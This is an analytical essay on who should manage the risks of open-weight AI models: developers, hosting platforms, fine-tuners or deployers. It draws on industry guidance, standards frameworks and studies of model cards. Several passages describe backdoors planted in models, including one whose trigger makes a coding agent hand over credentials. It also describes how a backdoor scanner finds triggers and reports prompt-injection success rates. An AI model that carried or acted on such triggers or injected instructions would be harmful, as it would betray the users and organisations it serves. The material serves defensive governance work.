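In 2023 the Stanford researchers found quite limited evidence of marginal risk for many kinds of harm. The evidence of harm from open models was better documented for sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images. They noted that licensing the most compute-intensive models would not have helped with these images, because image generators take far less computing power to train. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the NTIA, a US government technology policy agency, concluded a year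 later that the government should not restrict the open weights then available and should concentrate on understanding and managing the risks.

Those conclusions were about much weaker models. Since then, evidence has grown that open models give attackers practical help, at least for hacking, and the clearest example is Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. An analyst who applied the 2024 test faithfully could clear one year's models and recommend restricting the next year's.

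### What Microsoft and Nvidia advise

If deployers are to carry the burden, they need practical guidance. In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia for companies that run open-weight models. The guidance's premise, close to Buytaert's, is that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and not on openness alone. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that, in the two companies' view, whoever runs open weights may therefore have to supply the safeguards that a closed provider would have supplied.

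The guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. For the bank's payment assistant, a leaked account balance would fall under data protection, and an employee who approves every payment without reading it would probably fall under human and AI interaction.

Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should confirm where a file came from before they test what the model does. Somebody may have modified or repackaged the model on its way from the developer, and the guidance says no amount of behavioural testing can rule this out. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, to one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen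 models. When they ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the trigger made it hand over a project's credentials. A tester who did not know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong.

A cryptographic signature lets the recipient of a model detect whether anyone has altered it since the publisher signed it. Nvidia explains that the publisher generates the signature with a private key and releases it with the model, and the recipient checks it with a public certificate. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia want the company using it to record its integrity as an open risk, however well the model performs in tests.

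A valid signature shows who published the file, but not whether they trained the model honestly or well. Researchers at the security firm F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, point out that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process. Signatures are also harder to interpret once people modify models. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Checking the signature would expose such a change to a signed file. But if the attacker published the modified model as a new derivative under their own signature, the check would succeed, and the company deploying it would have to decide whether to trust the signer.

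Testing comes after checking a model's provenance, and companies that modify the model need to test it again. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that merging or compressing a model, like fine-tuning it, can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

The guidance leaves the remaining controls to the deploying company, which should filter the model's inputs, moderate its outputs, restrict who has access, limit request rates and have people oversee the results. Several layers are better than one, partly because the company can update a filter quickly, while a developer may take much longer to retrain a model and distribute new weights. The company should also watch for new variants of its model, changes to the site it came from, new methods of misuse and newly reported flaws. It has to respond promptly because attackers may read the same reports.

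The guidance is the first of a planned series and deals mainly with the model. Later papers will cover the systems and applications around it, where Buytaert thinks deployers have the most control. Nvidia expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Under Buytaert's principle, the purchase would make Nvidia responsible, as a distributor, for checking provenance and file integrity.

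### Small firms

A large bank can follow all this advice, but a business with twelve employees may not be able to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) helps explain the difference by distinguishing release, which determines whether the parts of an AI system are available, from access, which depends on what people need in practice to use them. The paper divides access into resourcing, such as the computing infrastructure to run the weights; technical usability, which depends on the user's skills; and utility, or how well the model serves the user's purpose.

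The small business that downloads the weights is also as free as the bank to install safeguards, but much less able to do so. A filter is often another model that needs its own computing power, and somebody has to set it up, read the logs and decide how to respond. If responsibility should follow control, it matters whether control means what a firm is free to do or what it has the resources to do.

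Some firms will make no effort to reduce the risks of the models they deploy. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint Security said that people in a hurry to adopt AI were not fully inspecting the models and tools they brought in. Many firms choose open weights to save money, so they are unlikely to spend the savings on monitoring. A fair price comparison would account for the safeguards that a closed provider includes.

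Supporters of the downstream view can point to cheaper ways of doing the job. A small firm can rent an open-weight model from a host that filters and monitors use, although the host then carries part of the burden. It can also use free tools such as Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia developed with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance and released on 1 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the tool combines shared definitions of risk with evaluations and with further training to correct the weaknesses they find. Artificial Analysis has also built the Microsoft and Nvidia risk categories into a public index of open and closed models. A firm can use the index to compare models before choosing one, but the published scores don't measure the effects of the firm's own fine-tuning.

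A better reply is that the most effective control may cost almost nothing. For example, a firm that cannot monitor an assistant's payments can block it from making any. Some firms should not deploy a model for some purposes, just as people who cannot pass a driving test should not drive. This reply is reasonable for firms that know their limits, but it does little to help the customers of firms that overestimate what they can manage.

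### Malicious users

The fraudster is also a deployer, and has complete control over a copy of the model but no wish to make it safer. Guidance for companies has no effect on such a person.

Buytaert holds users responsible for deliberate misuse, and they are surely to blame for it. But responsibility can mean preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards, and someone who chooses to commit fraud will not prevent it. The threat of punishment deters only people whom the authorities can identify and reach, so anyone who wants less fraud has to look for somebody else who can act.

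The letter's signatories count on defenders to use the same models, as Hugging Face did after the break-in. According to Shivam, Anthropic disputes that openness inherently favours defenders. The Firefox experiment gives this objection some support. A defender with the same model could have built the same attacks, but that would not have protected users who had not yet received the fixes. Equal access helps the side that can act faster, which for flaws like these is often the attacker.

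Defenders of open weights can also reply that a fraudster has plenty of other tools. This argument is convincing for phishing, but less so for the most dangerous abilities, where the alternative may be a closed model whose provider watches for abuse and shuts down accounts.

Buytaert largely accepts the objection for catastrophic misuse. He writes that release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control, so he allows governments to block it in exceptional cases. Applied consistently, his principle makes the developer responsible for such misuse. The argument for holding those who modify and deploy the model responsible is therefore much stronger for careless use and ordinary product failures than for serious misuse.

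### Missing information

Deployers may also have control without knowing enough to use it well. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* aims for people who depend on AI to be able to understand and secure what they are running. Developers often give them little information for doing so. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of their criteria for evaluation.

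Having the weights helps deployers check a model for some problems themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in model files. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scanner works because tampered models tend to memorise the examples used to tamper with them. It extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by whether the model reacts to it as it would to a backdoor trigger, for instance by concentrating its attention on the fragment and producing much less random output. The scanner then returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

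Users can run the scanner without knowing what the backdoor does or retraining the model. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed service could not run it. But it works best when a trigger produces one fixed response, and Microsoft does not claim it can find every kind of backdoor.

A deployer can also limit the damage from a fault that it never finds. ProjectDiscovery's altered model could leak the project's credentials only because it had access to them. A company that denied the model access to its credentials would not have lost them, even if it knew nothing about backdoors. This is probably the best answer to the objection about information, and it follows from Buytaert's emphasis on permissions.

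Permission settings do not help the clinic much, because the answer itself can do the harm and no setting will separate a correct dose from a wrong one. Having a doctor check every answer would be safe but would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save. If the clinic wants to check fewer answers, somebody has to test how often the model is wrong on questions like its patients'.

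## The view that each task should go to the actor best placed to do it

Supporters of a third view split the work of reducing risk into separate tasks and ask who is best placed to do each one. A developer can take dangerous material out of a model's training data, which a clinic cannot do, but the developer cannot test the model for a clinic it has never heard of. People who hold either of the first two views usually admit such limits, and the third view builds on the exceptions they make. Tse and colleagues want those who fine-tune or host a model to have their own risk processes, and Buytaert would let governments block a release in exceptional cases.

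### The fifteen tasks

On 11 April 2024, Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop for experts from industry, universities and civil society. In the report that followed in July, Srikumar and colleagues list 15 tasks, which they call mitigations. Ten are for preventing harm, two for detecting it and three for responding to it.

An appendix names at least one primary actor for each task. Seven tasks also have secondary actors, who should "consider, adapt, or support" the work.

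| Stage | Task | Primary actor | Secondary actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source training data responsibly and filter it | Upstream developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Evaluate safety and possible misuse, internally and with outsiders | Upstream developer | Adapter, application developer |
| Prevent | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Upstream developer, application developer | – |
| Prevent | Give downstream developers guidance and tools | Upstream developer | Adapter, and hosting platform in part |
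| Prevent | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Upstream developer | – |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting platform | – |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for the particular use | Adapter, application developer | – |
| Prevent | Release the model in stages | Upstream developer | – |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Upstream developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Sign or fingerprint the model | Upstream developer | – |
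| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended uses and user feedback | Upstream developer, application developer | Adapter, hosting platform |
| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Upstream developer, hosting platform, application developer | Adapter |
| Respond | Penalise users who break the rules | Hosting platform, application developer | – |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Upstream developer, hosting platform | Adapter |
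| Respond | Develop and follow standards for transparency reports | Upstream developer, hosting platform, application developer | – |

Responsibility for the tasks is shared unevenly. Upstream developers are primary actors for 12 of the 15 tasks, application developers for six, hosting platforms for five and adapters for one. Eight of the ten prevention tasks have a single primary actor, and in seven of those it is the upstream developer. Every task for detecting or responding to harm has at least two primary actors.

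Srikumar and colleagues call the assignment an initial consensus. The workshop's summary chart marks ten entries, across seven tasks, as meriting exploration, which correspond to the ten in the table's last column. Seven of these are for adapters, the people who fine-tune models, so the workshop settled least about their role. Adaptation was still new in 2024, and Srikumar and colleagues thought policymakers might need to watch it more closely as it matured.

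The assignment covers only four roles. Cloud companies, data suppliers, app stores, social networks and users are also on the report's map of the value chain, but they have no tasks.

The best-placed actor may still be unable to do a task well. For example, upstream developers share the job of planning how to withdraw a model, but they cannot recall released weights. They can only decide in advance when they would stop distributing the model, change its licence or end support.

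Disclosing that content is AI-generated has a similar limit. A developer can have an image model put a hidden mark in its pictures, and an application maker can add a visible label. With text, whoever runs the model has to add the mark as the model writes, and people who run their own copy can skip that step.

### Sexual images made without consent

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the division of work with non-consensual sexual images of real people. Suppose someone takes a coworker's photograph from a social network, uses an application built on an open-weight image model to turn it into a nude, and posts the result. Several actors could have prevented or limited the harm, but each would have needed different information.

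The upstream developer can screen the training data. To remove all sexual material, it only has to recognise it. Removing only the pictures whose subjects never consented is much harder, because a picture seldom shows whether anyone consented. Even perfect sorting might not be enough, since a model trained only on lawful adult images could combine what it learned from them with a stranger's face. Srikumar and colleagues worry about a similar combination involving children. They want developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content and to check their data against databases of known abuse images.

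Both the developer and an adapter can add filters that block sexual output. The adapter needs to know which filters came with the model and whether its own training has weakened them. For example, someone who fine-tunes the model to draw anatomy for medical textbooks might loosen a restriction on nudity and unintentionally make the model more useful for undressing people in photos.

The hosting platform comes next. It can remove models tailored to make these images, but its staff can't tell what a model is for from the weight files. They depend on the uploader's description, any sample pictures and complaints, unless the platform also runs the model and can see what people ask it to make.

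The maker of the application sees the photograph, the request and the result. It can refuse every request to undress someone without knowing who is in the photograph. Srikumar and colleagues also want applications to let users report abuse, but this helps less than it might because the person in the photograph is often not a user and may never learn which application made the image. Some applications exist specifically to undress people in photographs, and their owners have no reason to install a detector. Srikumar and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the research firm Graphika on how "undressing" images had moved from niche forums to a large online business.

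The social network where the image appears comes last. It needs to know only that the person pictured objects, which that person can report. It can then take the image down and look for copies, but by then other people have seen it.

The actors with the best chance of preventing the image thus know the least about it, and those who know the most can only limit the damage, which is a good reason to give all of them a role. Srikumar and colleagues also caution that the steps do not always form a single chain. If the offender runs the model at home and sends the image in a private message, no application maker or social network can intervene. A hosting platform could have helped only by removing the model before the offender downloaded it. The only other protection is whatever the developer or an adapter built into the weights.

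Srikumar and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison with end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the company that carries the messages cannot read them. Studies found that companies do not always need to see the content to limit abuse, although critics had argued that encryption would make abuse harder to detect. The social network in the example can likewise act without knowing anything about the model. The comparison suits the upstream developer less well, because the developer does not run a service for a downloaded model and so cannot close a user's account after complaints, as a messaging company can.

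### The Berkeley rule

A table has to assign tasks to roles in advance, and it treats every company in a role alike. An application maker has the same six primary tasks whether it employs twelve people or twelve thousand. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that depends on what each organisation can do. They wrote this voluntary guidance at the University of California, Berkeley, to supplement a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

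Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, an organisation takes responsibility for a task if it has enough information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability to do something constructive about the risk, or if it has substantially more of these than others in the value chain. They make this one of their high-priority steps and recommend applying it throughout the rest of their guidance.

Because the rule counts the opportunity to acquire skills, a wealthy company cannot avoid a task by never hiring anyone who could do it. The rule also requires less of a small firm that has neither the skills nor a realistic way to acquire them. This partly answers the objection that a firm can be free to install safeguards but lack the means to do so.

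Barrett and colleagues assign upstream developers tasks such as running tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, and identifying foreseeable misuse. They say downstream developers and deployers should assess the risks of their own use, ask the upstream developer for information they lack, and report serious flaws to it. These assignments are easy to accept because in each case one side clearly has something the other lacks.

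### Who should test a fine-tuned model

The rule is less helpful for the tasks that the workshop left partly open. Suppose a developer releases a model, a start-up with three employees fine-tunes it on medical conversations and publishes the result, and a clinic offers that version to its patients. Somebody should check whether the new version still responds safely to a patient who talks about suicide.

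The developer has the original tests and the model's results, employs people who run such tests, and could download the start-up's version. The start-up knows what it trained the model on and has the new version before anyone else. The clinic knows its patients and may be able to read the conversations. Each could do something constructive, so all three are responsible under the first condition.

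The second condition rules out few actors, because the rule does not rank their different advantages. The developer has the most skill, the start-up knows most about what changed in the model, and the clinic knows most about how patients use it.

Barrett and colleagues add that those who fine-tune a model should consider following the guidance for upstream developers when they extend the model substantially, because fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the base model lacks. The start-up might therefore be expected to consider that guidance, though not necessarily to follow it, and it could argue that a few thousand conversations are not a substantial extension.

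Each of the three organisations may leave the testing to the others, because testing takes time and money and the other two seem at least as responsible. This weakens one defence of the rule, which is that the overlap does no harm because three partial tests are better than none. That would be true if all three went ahead regardless of the others.

It would be sensible to break the tie by giving the task to whoever last changed the weights, because nobody could have tested that version earlier. The developer would then have to share its tests, and the clinic would still have to check the model for its own patients. The Partnership on AI table instead makes the upstream developer the primary actor for evaluation and the adapter a secondary one. That order makes sense for the original model but is hard to defend for a derivative that the developer may not know exists.

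### China's framework

TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, also assigns responsibility by role. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for clear safety responsibilities for model and algorithm developers, service providers and users, among others. This principle has been in the framework since v1.0 (2024). The principle covers users, who have no tasks in the Partnership on AI table, but doesn't name hosting platforms or adapters.

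The committee organizes its practical guidance more by activity than by type of company, with separate parts for developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. This is an advantage because companies in this business often have several roles at once. A bank that fine-tunes a model and runs it for customers, for example, would presumably need several of these parts, but would not have to decide first whether it was an adapter or an application developer.

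Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noted growing concern about the abuse of open models in the previous version of TC260's framework. In version 3.0, TC260 describes unreliable safeguards as a weakness of both closed and open models. The vendor of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. For open models, the committee says that people can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. A closed vendor could do much to solve its problem by letting auditors in, but no framework can solve the problems of open models by assigning repairs to one organisation.

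The government also has a much larger role than in the Partnership on AI report, where governments mostly put pressure on the value chain from outside. Government departments set rules and standards and monitor the risks, while companies carry the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the website of China's national radio. In the article, an official of a cybersecurity industry alliance says industry bodies can collect case studies, pass on incident notices and help draft standards.

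The framework is guidance without the force of law. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The interviewer adds that it specifies what is forbidden when downloading and using open models. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to carry out the tasks it assigns them than American companies do to follow the Partnership on AI table, which no regulator backs.

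### Tasks that nobody does

The usual objection to shared responsibility is that each actor may leave a task to another, so no one does it. Srikumar and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing studies that link such gaps to the actors' different incentives, knowledge and control. Poor documentation for downstream developers makes the gaps worse.

The objection applies most strongly to the post-release part of their own table, which lists several primary actors for every task. Suppose the bank discovers that a certain phrase makes its assistant reveal other customers' balances, and traces the fault to the downloaded model. It can block the phrase in its own product within hours. Other companies using the model have the same fault, but the bank gains nothing by telling them and may prefer to avoid the embarrassment.

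Srikumar and colleagues want all actors to share what they find. More specifically, Barrett and colleagues expect a downstream company to tell the upstream developer about any critical flaw that would seriously affect others. If the bank does so, the developer can prepare a fix, but it has no list of everyone who holds a copy. The hosting platform can put a warning on the model's page. Even if everyone does their part, a company that downloaded the files a year ago may miss the warning because it never looks at that page again, and one that got the files from somebody else may never have seen the page.

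The gaps arise mainly because independent companies handle different parts of an open model's life, and only partly because the work is shared. If the upstream developer alone were responsible, it would still not know who had its model, and if deployers alone were responsible, each would have to find the fault for itself. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that policy proposals too often assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. Naming a single responsible party on that assumption would make it clear whom to blame, but that party might not be able to do the work.

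Sharing a task causes trouble when a single label covers different jobs, as it does with monitoring. In the detailed text, Srikumar and colleagues ask upstream developers to watch public forums and social media for signs of misuse, and application makers to watch how people use their own products. Platforms that run models should monitor that use directly, while platforms that only store files should act on reports of abuse. These jobs hardly overlap. A company that reads the full description can tell which one is its own, but a company that reads only the table may reasonably think somebody else is already monitoring. Dividing the shared tasks until each has a single owner would be an easy improvement.

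The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a common system for sharing flaws that several companies need to know about. Nvidia and the alliance drafted the system, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in the summer of 2026, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). Members would report security incidents involving AI agents, analyse the evidence together and recommend what others should do. SAFE would help the bank's warning reach at least the companies that take part. It would help less with the untested medical model, because the lack of testing would not create an incident to report until a patient was harmed.

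Somebody has to notice the missing test earlier. In 央广网's report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a possible way to do this, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out further checks. A regulator who asked the clinic for its test results would find that there were none. This is probably the strongest of the proposed remedies for careless omissions, though it needs a regulator that has enough staff and has authority over the company. A regulator may have no authority over a start-up that publishes its model from another country, but it usually does have authority over the clinic that uses the model.

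In the summer of 2026, it was still unsettled who should do what after a release. A Chinese state-media commentary, reposted in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, supports open models but raises the question of who should disclose vulnerabilities, report major incidents and govern derivative versions. It calls for mechanisms to do all three but doesn't name anyone to run them.

### What companies have taken up since 2024

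Companies have taken on some of the tasks in the Partnership on AI table, but it is hard to credit the table for this. GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop, announced the report in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* and described it as guidance and a resource for policy and practice. GitHub distributes AI models itself and said that it reviews and updates its platform policies, but it did not commit to the tasks that the report gives to hosting platforms.

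The report has had some influence on other guidance. Barrett and colleagues list a 2024 work by Srikumar and colleagues, probably this report, among the resources for their rule. Srikumar and colleagues also thank Barrett among the experts who attended the workshop or reviewed the text. The two documents are therefore not fully independent, and their agreement that work should go to whoever can do it is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement between independent sources would be.

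The most recent example among upstream developers is DeepSeek, which published a summary of its risk policy in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the summary. DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels by comparing them with what already exists. It may publish the weights of any model weaker than the strongest open-weight model.

If a model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against its red lines, apply strict mitigations and get explicit approval. Before releasing the weights, it must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release. If the model is at the global frontier, DeepSeek must not publish the weights unless it can show and document an adequate safety margin.

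The Partnership on AI table lists misuse testing and staged release as upstream tasks, but IT之家 reports no connection between the policy and the workshop. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in stages. Microsoft and Nvidia now tell companies that run open-weight models to add their own filters and monitoring, which resembles the table's advice to application developers. The companies may have reached the same division of work independently, because each started with the tasks only it could do.

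That process is less likely to settle who should do a task that several actors could do. DeepSeek's policy covers its own models. A start-up that fine-tunes one of them still has to decide what to test again, and to decide well, it needs to know which tests DeepSeek ran and how the original model did on them.

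## What documentation and test records tell downstream developers

A firm with eight employees might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on 5,000 old messages from hospital patients, each paired with the reply a nurse sent. The product drafts replies to new messages, and a nurse reads each draft before sending it, but the firm cannot count on busy nurses to catch every mistake. Before the hospital uses the product, the firm has to find out how the model tends to fail, which languages it handles, what the developer's tests covered, and whether fine-tuning has changed what the model refuses.

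Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers may be unable to find the risks of their own changes if they lack access to the original model or information about it. An open-weight release gives them access to the model, and running their own tests can make up for some, but not all, of the missing information.

### What the firm can measure and what it must be told

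| Question | Can the firm measure it from the weights? | Main cost | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model fail on patients' messages? | Yes, for failures it thinks to look for | Clinicians' time | Failures it saw in training and testing |
| Under what conditions did the developer test it? | No | – | Everything |
| Which languages does it handle well? | Yes | Clinicians who read each language | Which languages it trained and tested for |
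| Has fine-tuning changed its refusals? | Yes, by comparing the two versions | Writing the test messages | Its own test messages and results |

A failure is usually easy to test for once somebody has thought of it. Suppose the model agrees too readily with patients who want to stop taking a blood thinner. If the firm suspects this, it can write fifty messages from such patients in an afternoon and count the bad draft replies. But the firm may never suspect it, even if the model's developer noticed the weakness months earlier.

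Rarer failures take more work to detect. If clinicians find no dangerous draft among 300 randomly chosen messages, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are dangerous. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are dangerous, it needs about 3,000 messages with none. At two minutes a draft, the first check takes 10 hours of a clinician's time and the second takes 100. Even if only 1 in 1,000 drafts were dangerous, a hospital that answers 500 messages a day would get one every two days on average.

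Running a model through a medical test costs far less than writing the test and paying doctors to mark it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The whole test cost $2.07 to run on Z.ai's GLM-5 and $3.73 on GLM-5.1. Those sums cover only the use of the models.

Outsiders' tests can suggest where to look, but general verdicts on open models are of little use to the firm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 closed ones. But in the cancer study, a group of cautious open-weight models had "hard failures" in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, against about 21% for the most aggressive closed models. Controlling a robot and choosing a cancer treatment are quite different from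 drafting a reply to a patient, so the firm still has to run its own test.

The firm should also test for prompt injection, an attack that isn't specific to medicine. Someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a patient's message. This matters most if the drafting tool can open medical records. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan published a tracker that includes tests of this weakness. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. If the firm had planned to use the Nvidia model, that result would be a good reason to keep the model away from the records.

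A downstream firm cannot determine the conditions of the developer's tests by experimenting on the weights. If the developer reports that its model answered 95% of medical questions safely, the firm needs to know how many questions there were, who or what judged the answers, and whether a filter was running. Such details can completely change a result. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge.

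The firm also needs to know which version the developer tested. The security company F5 (2026) gave three large models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scores of 88 to 92 on its safety index, but a version with 2 billion parameters scored below 2. F5 sells security products and designed the index itself, which is reason for some caution about the exact scores. Still, a firm that chose the small version to save money would be unwise to rely on test results for the large ones.

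A model's developer can easily state some facts that are harder for others to establish. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss, which means the model's training data does not cover later events. A downstream firm could estimate this date by asking the model about events, but reading it in the model card is quicker and more reliable. The firm can then expect the model not to know about later drug warnings unless the firm supplies them.

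Outsiders can measure how well a model handles different languages. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reported notable weaknesses in gpt-oss on multilingual tasks. If the hospital's patients write in English, Spanish, Polish and Vietnamese, the clinicians need 40 hours instead of 10, and the firm has to find clinicians who read each language. It could have another model translate the drafts for a single reviewer, but the translation might hide some of the mistakes. Switching the product off for untested languages would cost less.

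Nobody else has the firm's fine-tuned version yet, so only the firm can measure how its training affected refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. The firm's data might have the same effect because the nurses in its 5,000 examples hardly ever declined to help.

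To check, the firm can send the same 200 risky messages to the original model and to its own version. If the original handles 190 of them well and the new one only 170, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that won't discuss overdoses can't help a patient who has accidentally taken a double dose and needs urgent advice. If the developer had published its own test messages, the firm could reuse them and would have a result to compare with.

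### What 500 model cards contain

The obvious place to look for the developer's answers is the model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a card for 498 of them, or 99.6%, and safety-specific fields for 376, or 75.2%. (They also counted licences and use policies, which set rules for users rather than informing them.)

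The model cards varied widely in quality. Hugging Face's template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them out, and Chae and colleagues write that these sections are often underdeveloped. Developers frequently put safety information in a general introduction to the model, where it is hard to find.

Popular models did not have more thorough model cards. Chae and colleagues measured the depth of a card by counting its safety-related words, and the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that count. Cards for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the sparse and the detailed ones. The developer mattered more than downloads did. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

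Chae and colleagues conclude that demand is not improving the records, even though a widely used model has more users who could ask for them. Their evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because all 500 models are popular and the comparison leaves out obscure ones. Word count is also a crude measure of depth and can hide a modest relationship between popularity and depth. Still, if the hospital firm picked the most downloaded model in the hope of getting better records, it would probably be disappointed.

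### Why counting keywords overstates the useful information

The 75.2% figure appears to rest on the same word search, and it probably overstates how many cards would help the firm. Chae and colleagues listed words for each of twelve risk categories from NIST guidance, but some of those words also have ordinary meanings. "Capabilities" counts towards information security and towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impacts.

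A model card that praises a model's coding capabilities and explains how to install it in a Python environment would be counted under three risk categories without mentioning safety. Information security and weapons-related risks were the two most common categories in the study, at 288 and 256 models, but many of those cards may not discuss hacking or weapons.

In an earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) used a different list of words to search for discussions of ethics, and this kind of error occurred often. They read a sample of 243 Hugging Face cards that the search had picked out and found that 88 (36.2%) were irrelevant. The rate was 61.3% for GitHub README files, which introduce software projects.

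The words "disclaimer" and "private" caused most of the false hits in the cards. Many Hugging Face cards have a "disclaimer" explaining that the site's staff wrote the card, and "private" often referred to an unreleased dataset. Gao and colleagues dropped both words after finding that this would remove 46 false hits from their sample and only one real hit. The error rate for the newer list could be higher or lower than theirs, but a search that nobody checks by hand is likely to count a lot of irrelevant text.

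Even documentation that does discuss risks may be useless to a downstream firm. Gao and colleagues found identical ethics passages in many projects. Most documents outlined risks only briefly, and the few suggestions for reducing them were too vague to act on. Chae and colleagues describe similar habits in 2026. Developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" but do not say how they tested it or what went wrong.

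The hospital firm would learn little from a warning that a language model can produce harmful text, because it already knows this. It would learn much more if the developer reported that the model gave a wrong dose in 12 of 400 questions about children's medicines, and that most of the errors came from converting pounds to kilograms. The firm could then write more test questions of that kind, or have ordinary software do the conversion. A keyword count gives the warning and the detailed report roughly the same score.

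Counting words in model cards can also miss useful information that developers publish elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, described in a separate paper its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous. A small firm building on the model might miss that paper too.

### What developers report about their tests

Casper and colleagues read technical reports as well as model cards. Among organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose the most downloaded model or model family from each. They then looked for five kinds of safeguard that are especially important for open-weight models.

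Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Alibaba and Google covered it in one to three sentences, while IBM gave it a whole section. Only OpenAI reported testing modified versions of its model. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or methods for tracing its copies and derivatives.

Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They also left out separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published alongside their main ones, so some developers had done more for safety than these results suggest. The hospital firm could be reassured if a developer had fine-tuned its model on harmless data, retested it and seen no change, but should be more careful if the developer never tried this. The published record may look the same in both cases, which is a problem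 for the firm.

The review by Paskov and colleagues for the policy research organisation RAND covered more models, 37 families released between 2025 and April 2026. They considered existing evaluation practices suited to closed services and likely to overlook risks specific to open weights, so they proposed four evaluation approaches proportionate to those risks, numbered PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most met none.

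The two reviews reach similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent. Stephen Casper worked on both, and they probably cover some of the same models. Developers may also have improved since April 2026. For example, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires it to test some of its stronger models without guardrails before release, though downstream firms benefit only if DeepSeek publishes the results.

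Developers are not steadily publishing fuller records. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, showed improvements in 2024 and renewed declines in 2025.

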